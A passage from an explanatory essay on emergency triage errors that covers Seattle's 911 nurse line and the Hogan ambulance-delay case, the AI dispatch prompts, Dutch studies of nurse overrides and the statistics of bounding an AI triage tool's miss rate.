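An observational study also cannot establish that the wrong level caused the delay. Crowding could cause both, since nurses make more mistakes when they are rushed and everyone waits longer in a full department. Sax and colleagues found that under-triaged patients also had more long-term illnesses, took more high-risk medicines and had used more health care recently. These patients may have vague symptoms that take longer to assess at any triage level, whereas someone who arrives unconscious is treated at once. Statistical adjustment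 can account for such differences only as far as the records capture them.

Some errors may be missing from the data. If a seriously ill patient gave up waiting and went home, they never received the treatment that would have marked their triage level as too low. The 8 minutes could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much a wrong level changes a patient's wait.

The differences in medical history suggest that triage should draw on data about patients' histories, as Sax and colleagues recommend. These data make a second check worthwhile because they add new information. A nurse at a busy desk may not learn that a patient takes blood thinners, but that information may already be in the hospital's computer.

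### Seattle's nurse line

A caller at home lacks the protections of a waiting room. In February 2022, the Seattle Fire Department began transferring 911 callers with apparently minor problems to nurses at a call centre in Texas. The nurses work for the parent company of American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. They can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an AMR ambulance.

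Daniel Beekman reports in the Seattle Times article *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle’s 911 call triage under scrutiny* that the city previously required AMR to reach less urgent patients within an hour at least 90% of the time. AMR often failed, and the city charged it almost $1.4 million for late ambulances in 2021. When the nurse line opened, the city exempted nurse-ordered ambulances from any time standard. It also stopped tracking how long those patients waited.

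This change made classification errors more dangerous, even if dispatchers made no more of them. Previously, a one-hour response target applied to a caller wrongly placed in the low-urgency group. Now that caller could wait with no time limit. The fire department and AMR defend the exemption by saying it lets ambulances go to critical patients before stable ones. That is a good reason to set a longer limit, but a weak reason to have no limit and keep no record.

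Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 on April 8, 2022, about two months after the line opened. She had rheumatoid arthritis and couldn't get out of bed. The dispatcher transferred her to a nurse, and she called back four times that evening.

| Time | What Hogan reported | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 4:18 pm | Trapped in bed all day, with knee pain of 10 out of 10 | A nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours |
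| 4:26 pm | Couldn't get to the door to unlock it | A dispatcher suggested the building manager could help, and AMR promised to come as soon as it could |
| 4:55 pm | In too much pain to wait, and unable to get into a car | AMR estimated three to four hours |
| 5:25 pm | Had congestive heart failure | A dispatcher told her to stop calling |
| 8:28 pm | Still in a lot of pain | AMR estimated another 60 to 90 minutes |

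Nobody told Hogan about the expected wait during her first call. The nurse and the AMR dispatcher discussed it after she hung up. The nurse also didn't ask about her medical history, which included a heart attack. When Hogan mentioned her heart failure an hour later and asked whether it would move her up the queue, the dispatcher answered, "We're not going to play that game."

AMR called Hogan at 2:29 am, more than ten hours after the first call, and left a voicemail saying an ambulance was on its way. Three minutes after the crew reached her building, AMR logged "patient not found" and the ambulance went elsewhere. Hogan had told the fire department and AMR that crews could break down her door. Someone found her body in the apartment six weeks later.

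### Four calls that changed nothing

Hogan's own later calls served as callbacks, since each gave staff a chance to correct the response. Two of them added important information, that she was alone behind a locked door and that she had a serious heart condition. But the dispatchers looked up her file, saw that she was already waiting for a nurse-ordered ambulance, and passed on AMR's latest estimate. Experts told Beekman that dispatchers should reassess patients each time they call. The Seattle dispatchers treated the nurse's decision as settled, and Hogan had no way to reach the nurse line directly with new information.

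The fifth call is the clearest missed opportunity. It came just after the nurse's four-hour limit had run out, so the service was failing to deliver even the response it had chosen for the patient. Passing the limit triggered no action because no rule linked the nurse's recommendation to AMR's queue. Beekman's *Seattle patient’s 10-hour wait for ambulance raises concerns about 911 triage systems* reports that the fire department confirmed it has no automatic triggers for upgrading a call, although Fort Worth's nurse line has upgraded patients after repeated calls or unexpected delays.

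Three dozen patients who called 911 after Hogan got AMR ambulances before hers set out. Dispatchers hadn't sent these patients to the nurse line. Some were surely sicker than Hogan, but AMR could be fined only for reaching them late, not for reaching her late. This gave it a financial reason to leave her until last, whatever her condition. A category that affects both medical priority and the contractor's costs can delay a patient for both reasons.

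Whether the first category was wrong remains in dispute. Medical experts for the city and AMR argued that staff had responded appropriately to knee pain. Experts for Hogan's estate argued that lying immobile for so long probably made her heart problems worse and contributed to her death. Both sides could be partly right, since a low-urgency label might have been reasonable for the knee pain at 4:18 pm but not after Hogan mentioned her heart an hour later.

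The cause of death is uncertain too. The medical examiner attributed it to probable heart disease and dated it to April 9, but nobody did an autopsy. Investigators found food and receipts from before the 911 calls and no sign of activity afterwards. But phone records show calls from Hogan's phone to a bank and a medical clinic on April 10, so she may have been alive a day after the ambulance left. If so, she could still have died because she never got to hospital, but it is harder to blame the ten hours themselves.

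Hogan's is also only one case, which Beekman found through court documents and public records. Nobody can tell how unusual the wait was, because the city had stopped collecting the figures. AMR has pointed out that it no longer pays late penalties on the calls that still have time standards, and credits the nurse line and better recruiting. But the new rules alone would account for some improvement, because if a city stops counting thousands of low-priority rides, any late ones among them can no longer lead to a penalty.

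### A case from before the AI prompts

No AI prompted the dispatcher to transfer Hogan. The fire department started using live AI prompts in December 2023, about 20 months after her calls. The prompts come from Corti, a Danish company that the department had worked with since 2019, and its dispatchers already used call-taking software built by Corti. But the department says that before the live prompts, it used Corti's AI only to check the quality of completed calls.

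Some summaries get this wrong. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an AI-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the use of Corti's AI contributed to delays and at least one wrongful death lawsuit. It gives the lawsuit as a reason for classing the matter as an "incident", in which harm has occurred, rather than a "hazard". The Hogan lawsuit is the only wrongful death case in the newspaper reports, and it can't support that classification.

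The case is still relevant to AI because it shows what can happen to any caller put on this response path by mistake. The waits have no contractual limit, the city doesn't record them, and a caller's new symptoms may not reach the nurse. All of this was still true when the AI began suggesting which callers to send down the same path.

### What the prompts changed

Corti's AI listens to every 911 medical call in Seattle and displays a message on the dispatcher's screen when it judges that a call belongs with the nurse line. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the Seattle Fire Department introduced the prompts because dispatchers differed in how often they used the nurse line, and it wanted them to be more consistent. The department's *2023 annual report* gives a different purpose, briefly mentioning an "AI component" that would route calls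 more quickly.

Corti announced in 2024 that transfers to the nurse line had risen by 50%, and the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the company's technology. In May 2026 a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32%. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that dispatchers had not become more consistent. But he described the system as validated and said the next step was to use it for more serious calls.

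A 32% rise in transfers can't validate a triage system. Dispatchers may have stopped sending ambulances to people who needed only advice, but the extra callers may also have included people who needed an ambulance quickly. Dispatchers transferred about 8,000 callers in 2025. If the 32% rise lasted, it accounts for roughly 1,900 of them, and if those callers were like the rest, about 1,100 ended up waiting for an ambulance with no time limit. The number who were under-triaged is unknown.

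The nurses' decisions are only a rough guide to whether calls were classified correctly. By AMR's figures for 2024, nurses sent 59% of Seattle's transferred callers to emergency departments by ambulance and another 14% in ride-share cars. The line exists to keep people out of hospital, but Sayre says the nurses struggle to find anywhere else that can see a patient, so a trip to hospital doesn't prove that the call was urgent or that the dispatcher made an error. AMR also says that nurses rarely send a caller back to the fire department for an immediate response. That could mean that dispatchers and the AI choose well, or that the nurses give too much weight to the earlier decision that the call was minor.

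The prompts Beekman describes also suggest only moves to a less urgent response, and nothing in the accounts of the system indicates that they warn dispatchers against a transfer. A tool like this can reduce over-triage but can do little to reduce under-triage, unless a dispatcher treats the lack of a prompt as a reason to reconsider.

The fire department's main defence is that dispatchers make the final decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti likewise says its product supports trained dispatchers and doesn't override them. Both statements may be accurate, and an optional prompt is safer than an automatic transfer. But the department can't credit the prompts with a rise in transfers and also treat them as having no influence on who gets transferred. If dispatchers follow some bad suggestions, harm can result even though they were free to refuse them.

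In defence of the prompts, Fire Chief Harold Scoggins also said that calls were rising rapidly and the department had only so many crews to send, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). This is a serious argument, because an ambulance taking a patient with a sore throat to hospital can't go to a stroke patient. To judge whether the prompts help, the city would have to compare the time they save for urgent patients with the harm to callers they divert wrongly. When Beekman asked whether the AI improved callers' outcomes, the department had no measures to share.

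The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), which the city published in August 2026, covers Corti Assistant, a separate product that transcribes ambulance crews' conversations with patients to help the crews write their notes. The crews tell patients about the transcription beforehand and review the transcript before using it. None of this applies to the prompts that dispatchers see during 911 calls.

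### The settlement and the council's questions

The Hogan lawsuit ended in August 2026 without a trial, so no court decided whether the ambulance wait caused her death. Her estate dropped the city from the case and settled with AMR a few hours later on confidential terms (Beekman, *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman’s 10-hour ambulance wait*). Washington state requires cities to disclose their settlements, but the city was no longer a party. The judge had earlier refused to dismiss the case because the facts were in dispute, and had found that the city owed Hogan a duty of care.

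The city was also slow to find the fault in its own system. A service that doesn't measure its delays can leave a bad response rule in place for years. Lisa Herbold, who chaired the city council's public safety committee when the nurse line opened, and Tim Burgess, deputy mayor from 2022 to 2025, both told Beekman for *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that they hadn't known the city had stopped tracking some ambulance waits. In September 2025 the city signed a new five-year contract with AMR that kept the exemption.

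The council's public safety committee questioned fire officials in September 2026. Scoggins told its chair, Bob Kettle, that AMR was responsible for tracking nurse-ordered ambulances because these lower-level calls "are now out of our system". Kettle wants the city to track the waits and consider setting time standards. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that AMR would have to agree to any such change before the contract runs out. Scoggins said the department had not yet asked.

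Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program, without giving details. In November, The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) added that the 2019 warning about bias came with a recommendation that the department plan to share details with the public. An evaluation that counted only transfers and accepted prompts would repeat the mistake of treating more transfers as success. The researchers would need to know what happened to callers after the transfer, including how long each one waited. For nurse-ordered ambulances, they would have to ask AMR.

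## How strictly a protocol should bind

Pamela Hogan's later calls changed nothing, partly because no rule required anyone to reconsider the nurse's first decision. Other services give their staff more discretion or build in more chances to reconsider decisions. Protocol rigidity is how tightly a protocol binds the people who use it. It depends on whether staff may override the category, whether they may change the response without changing the category, and what, if anything, triggers reclassification.

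At Dutch out-of-hours GP services, a nurse picks one of 56 main complaints and asks the questions that go with it. Software called the Netherlands Triage Standard then produces an urgency level, which the nurse may raise or lower, often after consulting the supervising GP. ProQA, the software version of the Medical Priority Dispatch System, is stricter and allows overrides only to a higher level. Many agencies forbid even upward overrides. In *Green vs. Yellow*, Braunschweiger reports asking dispatchers on ProQA courses whether their agency lets them override and invariably hearing "no". The criteria-based systems common in Nordic countries are looser. According to *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, call takers using them rely on their own experience to conduct the interview instead of reading out scripted questions.

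A service can be loose on one question and strict on another. Seattle's dispatchers may ignore the AI's prompts, for example, but waiting callers are not automatically reassessed.

### The argument for strict protocols

The usual case for forbidding departures runs like this:

1. Staff who follow the same protocol treat similar callers alike, while staff who may depart from it don't.
2. When staff depart from a protocol, they are wrong more often than right.
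3. So a service that forbids departures becomes both more consistent and more accurate.

Angelo Salvucci, a Californian medical director, makes a version of this argument in HMP Global Learning Network's *Dispatchers vs. MPDS; Unusual DNR Orders; 'Vertical' Response Times* (2007). He points out that a protocol contains the lessons of thousands of similar calls and that strict adherence has worked well in aviation, though he grants that an experienced dispatcher might seem the better judge.

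The first premise has good support. In England, clinicians often reassess callers by phone after a first triage. *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* found that these clinicians downgraded 74% of calls and upgraded 12%, and that the outcome depended substantially on which clinician took the call, even though all used the same digital system. *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses* (O'Cathain, Munro and colleagues, 2007) tested whether similar variation among Scottish nurses using shared software arose because some were more willing to take risks.

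Decision software may also make triage safer. In the Danish study *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners*, a panel of 24 physicians judged 1,294 recorded calls. They found clinically relevant under-triage in 3.7% of the calls taken by nurses with decision software and 7.3% of those taken by GPs. The nurses over-triaged 9.1% of their calls, significantly more than the GPs did. The comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the difference between nurses and GPs, and the nurses may just have had a lower threshold for urgent care.

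The second premise is the one that studies of overrides can test.

### Three Dutch studies of overrides

Dutch researchers have compared the urgency level assigned by the software with the final level, after any override, for callers with three kinds of complaint. In each study they listened to recorded calls and obtained the eventual diagnosis from the patient's GP. They mainly tested whether patients with a dangerous condition got a high urgency level, which generally means help within an hour.

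| Complaint | Callers | Levels changed by staff | Sensitivity, software → final | Specificity, software → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest discomfort | 2,023 | 13.2% | 73% → 86% | 43% → 34% |
| Possible stroke | 1,269 | 42.6% | 72% → 86% | 48% → 40% |
| Shortness of breath | 1,833 | 30.2% | 56% → 54% | 61% → 65% |

The thesis *Telephone triage of patients with chest discomfort* concludes that overruling makes triage safer, and the figures for chest discomfort support this. Of the 2,023 callers, 285 had an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina) or another life-threatening condition. By overruling, the nurses gave a high urgency level to about 35 more of these patients, but also to about 143 more callers who had no such condition, which is roughly four extra false alarms for each extra emergency caught.

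The nurses caught 35 extra emergencies, about twice as many as caution alone would explain. About 9% of the callers whom the software rated as low urgency had a dangerous condition, so upgrading the same net number of callers at random would have caught about 17.

Most of those extra upgrades were still unnecessary, so the second premise is true and the nurses were wrong more often than right. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a missed emergency does more harm than a false alarm. If a missed emergency is counted as 10 times as bad, the overrides prevented 350 units of harm and caused 143. A service should forbid overrides only if it considers a missed emergency less than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

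Overrides did even better for possible strokes. *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* (Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, 2020) found that just over half the callers had a stroke, a transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage that often precedes a stroke) or another dangerous condition. Based on the paper's percentages, overrides caught about 97 more of these patients but added about 46 false alarms. Specificity fell by eight points. Erkelens and colleagues suggest that overruling did not compromise efficiency, because the confidence intervals for specificity overlap, but overlap is a poor test when both figures describe the same callers.

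Shortness of breath is a counter-example. In *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024) found that staff lowered the urgency level for 325 callers and raised it for 228. Overall, these overrides led to 63 fewer false alarms and 5 more missed emergencies, though the increase in missed emergencies could easily be due to chance. If it was real, the overrides were slightly worthwhile when a missed emergency is counted as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and slightly harmful when it is counted as 20 times as bad. Either way, they did not fix the software's main failure. Of the 305 patients with life-threatening conditions, 140 still received a low urgency level.

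That result counts against the idea that nurses do better because they can hear the patient, since listening should help most with breathlessness. But in about half of these calls, someone else phoned on the patient's behalf. The calls also date from the first full year of the Covid pandemic, when nurses had little experience of the most common dangerous cause of breathlessness.

### Dispatchers and doctors

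The study that Salvucci was commenting on covered a year of calls to the London Ambulance Service. It compared calls that dispatchers had raised from CHARLIE to DELTA with calls they had left at CHARLIE. The odds that a crew took the patient to hospital under blue lights were 0.89 times as high for the raised calls as for the others. They should have been higher for the raised calls if the dispatchers were recognising sicker patients.

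But the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.34 to 2.33, so the true odds could have been anywhere from about a third as high to more than twice as high. The figures for cardiac arrest are even less informative. The study found no sign that London dispatchers could spot calls needing more help, but it didn't show that they couldn't. Its lead author, Jeff Clawson, created the dispatch system.

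When nurses ask emergency physicians for a second opinion on the software's recommendation, the physicians often change it. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety of an Emergency* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,196 such calls to a phone line in Minnesota and Wisconsin. The physicians agreed with the software in 56% of cases, chose a less urgent option in 34% and chose a more urgent one in 10%.

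About a third of the downgraded patients went to an emergency department within 72 hours anyway, and 92% of those went home from there. By the study's counts, hospitals admitted, observed or transferred about 2.5% of all downgraded patients, compared with about 7% of upgraded ones. So the physicians were probably distinguishing sicker patients from healthier ones, though their advice also affected who went to hospital. The study collected no data on deaths, intensive care or missed diagnoses, and it can't show whether the downgrades were safe.

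These studies don't support a general rule for or against overrides. The Dutch staff were nurses who could consult a GP, while London's dispatchers worked from a script. The quality of the protocol also matters, because an override is more useful when the original recommendation is poor. According to *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score*, the Dutch chest pain protocol came from expert consensus, and nobody had validated it before its introduction.

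In the same study, two short scoring systems for heart disease outperformed the existing protocol, and would have sent fewer people to hospital unnecessarily while missing a similar number of major events. A service whose nurses repeatedly override the chest pain protocol could replace it, which would help all patients, including those whose nurses never override it.

### What staff know and the protocol doesn't ask

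The main argument against strict protocols is that staff notice things the protocol has no question about. Braunschweiger gives the example of a caller with a mild headache who says he has a condition that makes him lose consciousness quickly when he gets one. A mild headache is an ALPHA call. The condition he describes needs a CHARLIE response, but the software has nowhere to enter it.

Nurses notice much that isn't in the caller's words. In interviews for *Tinkering and overruling the computer decision support system* (2020), 24 Dutch triage nurses listened to recordings of their own calls and explained their reasoning. During the calls, they had judged tone of voice and breathing and formed a mental picture of the patient. A review, *The telephone nursing dialogue process*, adds that some nurses touch the matching spot on their own body while checking where the caller's pain is.

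When the software's answer didn't fit their own assessment, the nurses could overrule it, comply with it or hand the decision to a GP. They could also "tinker", which meant adjusting what they entered until the software recommended the urgency they already had in mind.

Tinkering shows that some nurses choose a category with its response in mind. A nurse who thinks a man needs an ambulance within 15 minutes chooses the answers that will produce one. Tinkering also weakens the case for a ban on overrides, because a ban prevents only the visible ones. A nurse who may not overrule the software can still enter the pain as more severe than the caller described, and the record will show that the nurse complied.

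Records can be misleading even when a protocol allows overrides. In about 20% of the stroke calls, Erkelens and colleagues couldn't tell the final urgency from the record. A nurse might tell the caller that an ambulance was coming immediately but leave the software showing a three-hour response. For these calls, three GPs who didn't know the diagnosis had to work out what the nurse had decided.

In ProQA, an override produces a code ending in zero, such as 10-C-0, so that reviewers can find every one. Braunschweiger recommends that dispatchers also write down their reason, and that the agency's quality team review it. Punishing dispatchers for honest departures would encourage tinkering. *Applying Reasonableness*, an article in the dispatch academy's own *IAED Journal*, seems to recognise this, since it urges reviewers to treat deviations as chances to teach.

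### When an AI assigns the category

An AI that reads a transcript misses the caller's tone of voice and breathing, though one that listens to the call may pick them up. A dispatcher also knows roughly what response each label will get a caller that night. This knowledge is harder to supply to a classifier, which is usually given only the labels' definitions.

Suppose the fictional ambulance service takes a call with a 5% chance of being urgent and a 95% chance of being minor. Under the loss matrix, labelling it minor has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units, and labelling it urgent has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 units, so minor is the better label. Now suppose that minor callers are waiting four hours instead of one, and that the harm to an urgent caller stuck among them rises from 10 units to 30. The expected loss from the minor label becomes 1.5 units, so urgent is now the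 better label, even though the chance that the call is urgent is still 5%. A dispatcher who could see the queue would switch to the urgent response, but an AI still using the old loss matrix would label the call minor.

An AI trained on past decisions picks up some of this knowledge, because the labels already include the nurses' adjustments. But those adjustments suited the responses in use at the time. If a service stops setting a time limit for one category, as Seattle did for callers sent to its nurse line, experienced staff can start keeping patients who worry them out of that category the next day. The AI will keep assigning those patients to it until someone retrains it or changes its instructions.

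This flexibility works better in the choice of response than in the choice of category. If the dispatcher may send an urgent crew to a call that stays labelled minor, the patient gets help and the record remains accurate. The service can then see how often staff found the standard response inadequate, and for which categories. If staff can get a faster ambulance only by choosing a false category, the service doesn't get this information, and its next AI trains on the false labels.

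### Acting before the diagnosis

A service can also reduce its dependence on the first classification. The nuclear industry did this after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Mechanical faults started the accident, and the President's Commission that investigated it concluded that human errors made it much worse.

A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant, but the operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system, and concluded that the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, explains that the procedures of the time required operators to diagnose the cause before they knew which steps to follow. Even after a correct diagnosis, the procedures were little help if the equipment they called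 for wasn't working.

The industry replaced these with procedures based on symptoms. Operators watch a few measurements that matter in any accident, such as the temperature, pressure and amount of the coolant, and each measurement has its own instructions. If the coolant is close to boiling, they keep pumping in water, whether the cause is a stuck valve, a broken pipe or something nobody anticipated. This keeps the reactor cool while they look for the cause.

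These procedures still bind the operators tightly, but operators now classify instrument readings instead of theories about the plant. The result depends more on the people who write the instructions in advance. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, planned its own analyses to check the methods that reactor makers used to develop those instructions.

A protocol can act on a symptom without a diagnosis only when the same first action suits nearly all of the symptom's causes. In emergency medicine, this works for the sickest patients. A dispatcher who hears that someone isn't breathing starts resuscitation instructions without knowing whether the cause is a heart attack or an overdose. It is harder to do for other patients. Chest pain, for example, calls for opposite responses depending on whether it comes from a blocked artery or a pulled muscle, and a caller has no instruments to tell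 which it is.

### Waiting before sending a vehicle

England's ambulance services instead tried spending longer on the classification. Previously, they had 60 seconds to assess most emergency calls before the clock started on their response target, whether or not the call handler had finished. About 3% of calls were classed as Red 1, the most urgent category, and another 40–45% as Red 2. Both categories had a target of eight minutes, so services sent vehicles before they knew what was wrong, sometimes several to one caller, and cancelled the ones they didn't need.

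Under the Ambulance Response Programme, call handlers could take up to 180 seconds before sending help. But they first asked three questions about consciousness and breathing, and sent help at once if the answers suggested a cardiac arrest. They also recorded the caller's main problem at the start to identify other life-threatening conditions early.

In *Ambulance Response Programme*, Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017) compared services that had made the change with four that had not yet, allowing for season, number of calls and hours lost waiting at hospitals. They kept London separate because too much else was changing there. Of 30 measures, 23 improved, 5 showed no significant change and 2 got worse, both for lower-priority calls. The largest gains were in the use of vehicles. Turner and colleagues estimated that making the change in every service in England would free the equivalent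 of 10,243 vehicle responses a week.

The share of Red 2 calls reached within eight minutes also rose, by 6.6%. The time until the first vehicle reached the scene fell for both Red 1 and Red 2 calls, which is better evidence of faster help, because a service can hit a target more often just by starting its clock later. Waiting longer to send a vehicle seems to have got help to the most urgent patients sooner, because more vehicles were free.

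The evidence on safety is thinner. Services reported adverse incidents every week and identified no serious ones linked to the change, but missed emergencies often don't appear in a service's records. The early questions picked out about 75% of the most urgent calls and cardiac arrests before full triage began. If the fictional service did as well with its 200 critical calls, the other 50 could each wait up to two minutes longer for a vehicle to set out, a long delay for someone whose heart has stopped. South Western Ambulance Service also tested limits of 240 and 300 seconds, and Turner and colleagues judged up to 240 seconds to be the best balance.

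A second phase changed the call categories. Only 6% to 11% of calls in the three trial services required an eight-minute response, down from nearly half. The new categories were too different from the old ones for a fair comparison with other services, and Turner and colleagues say they can't call the new model better or worse. They estimated that an early version of it would free another 4,500 responses a week. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that the programme would free up to 750,000 vehicles a year. That is close to the two weekly estimates combined over a year, so nearly a third of the figure appears to come from the second phase, which had no control group.

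The health secretary approved the changes for all of England in July 2017, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2017). The designers had expected the extra time, among other things, to help call handlers settle more calls by phone without sending anyone, but the share of calls settled this way didn't change in the controlled comparison.

### Time limits and routes back to an ambulance

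English call handlers got more time to classify a call before anyone acted on it. A nurse line, which classifies callers a second time, is safe only if patients can still get an ambulance from there. Beekman found that American cities have arranged this in different ways.

| Place | Who runs or ran the nurse line | City's time limits for nurse-ordered ambulances |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, Washington | AMR | Kept |
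| Washington, D.C. | AMR's parent company | Kept |
| Fort Worth, Texas | The 911 agency itself | Kept |
| Spokane, Washington | AMR | Waived |
| Santa Clara County, California | AMR | Waived |

The same company serves cities that waive the limits and cities that don't, so a city can choose to have a nurse line without waiving them. Vancouver records how long these patients wait and can penalise AMR for delays. In Santa Clara County, Ken Miller, the medical director who helped launch the line under a contract like Seattle's, said he was "never satisfied I had enough transparency".

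Washington, D.C., has the most thorough safeguards of the five. Its contract puts a nurse inside the 911 centre, connects the company's computers to the city's and requires nurses to check medical histories. That check might have revealed Hogan's heart condition during her first call. Dispatchers can transfer only callers whose complaint is on an approved list, which includes indigestion, sunburn and flu-like symptoms, according to Georgetown University. The nurse's options include referral back to 911 and a basic ambulance from AMR, according to DC FEMS's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

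The city also tested its line in a randomized trial. When a call qualified, the call taker's computer in effect flipped a coin to decide whether to offer the nurse as an option, according to The Lab @ DC's *Stronger Evidence for a Stronger DC*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse triage in 911 call centers drops ambulance dispatches by 41%* reports that the share of calls leading to an ambulance dispatch fell from 97% to 56%. Because the offer was random, the line very likely caused the drop, and a city can evidently keep its time limits and still send far fewer ambulances. But the trial's main outcomes were the use of ambulances, emergency departments and primary care, which don't show how many of the diverted callers needed an ambulance after all.

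Some of the experts Beekman interviewed proposed that, at minimum, an ambulance ordered by a nurse must arrive within the period the nurse recommended. Hogan's ambulance would have been due within four hours. The rule uses the judgement of urgency the nurse has already made, but a city would still have to decide what to do if no ambulance has arrived by then. Fort Worth sometimes reconnected the patient with a nurse and sometimes sent a paramedic to check on them.

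## Putting a limit on the error rate

Overrides and time limits help misclassified patients. A service also needs to know how many to expect, and a test gives only an estimate. In the fictional ambulance service, the AI missed 30 of 200 critical calls, an observed miss rate of 15%. Another 200 critical calls might have produced 24 misses, or 37. The true miss rate is the share the AI would miss over a very long run of similar calls, and nobody can observe it directly.

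An upper bound is the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test result. For 30 misses in 200, an observed rate of 15%, the standard exact method gives an upper bound of about 20% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 20% or more, a test of this size would show 30 or fewer misses at most 5% of the time. A service can use the 15% for planning, but it should use the 20% for any limit it promises the public.

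### When a test finds no misses

Suppose the AI catches every emergency in a test. Its observed miss rate is zero, but its true rate almost certainly isn't. If the AI misses a share p of emergencies, it catches any one of them with probability 1 − p, and it catches n unrelated emergencies in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes such a perfect run only 5% likely:

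(1 − p)^n = 0.05

To show a miss rate below 1%, the service needs to catch all of at least 299 emergencies, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05. If no emergencies are missed and n is above 30, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

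Only 2% of the fictional service's calls are critical, so the service would need about 15,000 calls to find 299 critical ones. Reviewers would have to establish the true category of all 15,000, because nobody knows in advance which are critical. The number of calls needed rises quickly if the AI misses any of the critical ones.

| Misses in the test | Critical calls needed to show a rate below 1% | Total calls at 2% critical |
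|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 14,950 |
| 1 | 473 | 23,650 |
| 2 | 628 | 31,400 |

The service has to choose a row before it starts the test. If it plans for 299 emergencies and extends the test whenever a miss turns up, it will pass a bad AI more than 5% of the time. Good systems also often fail. An AI with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 emergencies without a miss, so failing the test doesn't show that an AI's miss rate is above 1%.

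The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives zero when there are no misses, so many published error bars can't put a limit on the error rate in that case. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that the formula also makes error bars too narrow for small tests in general. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which standard software can calculate, and consider the exact method somewhat too cautious.

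Some studies of triage AI include so few of the sickest patients that the choice of formula for the limit hardly matters. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* reports that its best model recognised 87.8% of 90 high-urgency patients, but only four patients were in the most urgent class. Even a model that caught all four could have a true miss rate of 53%, because a model with that miss rate would still catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05).

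### Sixteen versions of the same emergency

The 299 emergencies also have to be separate cases. An AI that recognises a stroke in a 60-year-old man will probably also recognise it when the same case is rewritten with a woman or an uninsured patient, so the second answer adds little evidence.

In the ChatGPT Health test, the 64 emergency responses came from only two emergencies, each written in two versions and tested under 16 conditions. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists the misses for each of the four written cases.

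| Written case | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with data | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with data | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

A reviewer for the journal told Ramaswamy and colleagues that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times", because the variations hardly changed the results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four cases in its plain version, with no added comments or obstacles.

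Statisticians allow for such repetition with clustered standard errors, which take into account how alike the answers within each group are. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a group whose answers always match counts as a single observation, while unrelated answers count separately. If the 64 responses were independent, the 95% interval around the 52% under-triage rate would run from about 39% to 64%. Grouping them by written case widens it to 14% to 89%. Grouping them by medical condition gives 2% to 101%, and the impossible upper end is a sign that the formula doesn't work here. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also fail on small data sets, and two emergencies are too few for any formula to produce a useful miss rate.

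The same problem affects the good news from that test. ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in the 128 responses for the four emergencies that the researchers added later. The upper bound on the miss rate is 2.3% if these count as 128 separate emergencies, but 53% if they count as four. Because there were no misses, an evaluator can't tell from the data how much the versions of each emergency resemble one another, so a cautious one would use 53%. Either bound covers only emergencies like the ones the researchers picked.

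In a larger test, reported in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots 28 written psychiatric emergencies and found 23 misses in 415 responses, or 5.5%. Treating the responses as independent would give an interval of about 4% to 8%. The researchers accounted for the same cases and chatbots appearing repeatedly, and reported a wider interval of 1.8% to 15.9%.

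Testing several versions of the same emergency is still the right way to find out whether a patient's race or a relative's comment changes the answer, but it is a poor way to reach 299 cases. A vendor could exceed that number with 16 versions each of 19 emergencies, and the results would be closer to 19 independent observations than to 304.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An upper bound describes an AI at one fixed setting. A service may prefer to choose an acceptable miss rate first and then find a setting that meets it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents a four-step method for this that works with any model's scores, even badly calibrated ones.

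1. Choose a loss, a number that records how badly the AI did on one case. Here it is 1 if the AI misses a critical call and 0 if it catches it.
2. Collect cases with known categories that the AI didn't train on. Here they are the 200 critical calls.
3. Calculate the average loss on those cases at each possible threshold.
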